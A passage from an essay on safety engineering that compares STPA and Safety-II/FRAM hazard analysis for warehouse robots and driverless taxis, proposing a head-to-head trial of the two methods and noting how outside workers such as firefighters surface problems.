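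If the language model identifies a hazard that matches none of the known types, the robot does not proceed until someone has written a rule for it. As in the packing hall, a person has to supply the adjustment. This does not help if the language model fails to notice the hazard.

### What Safety-II added to hazard analysis

Supporters of Safety-II are unfair to STPA when they describe conventional analysis as a search for broken parts. The force limits on cobots, the colour of a mode light, a sensor for stairs and a readable code are all controls on hazards, and recommending them doesn't require a new definition of safety.

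The FRAM studies mostly add a description of the help that people already give. An STPA team in the warehouse would ask how a worker might fail to find a robot. It would be less likely to record all the ways in which workers succeed, and might not notice when a new system removed some of those ways. A company about to replace its operators has good reason to want such a record. Without one, it may learn what they did only after they have gone, as happened to the Danish health managers who had to rehire their secretaries.

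A fair comparison of STPA and FRAM would have two teams analyse the same warehouse before the robots arrived, each using one method and given the same number of hours. A year later, the company could check how many of its stoppages, wrong positions and injuries each team had foreseen, and how many useful practices each had told it to keep. Stoppages are frequent enough for a single warehouse to produce a result.

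On public roads, many of the people worth watching do not work for the company. San Francisco's firefighters learned how driverless taxis behave around hoses and fire engines while trying to do their jobs, and the city knew of the problem because the firefighters reported it.
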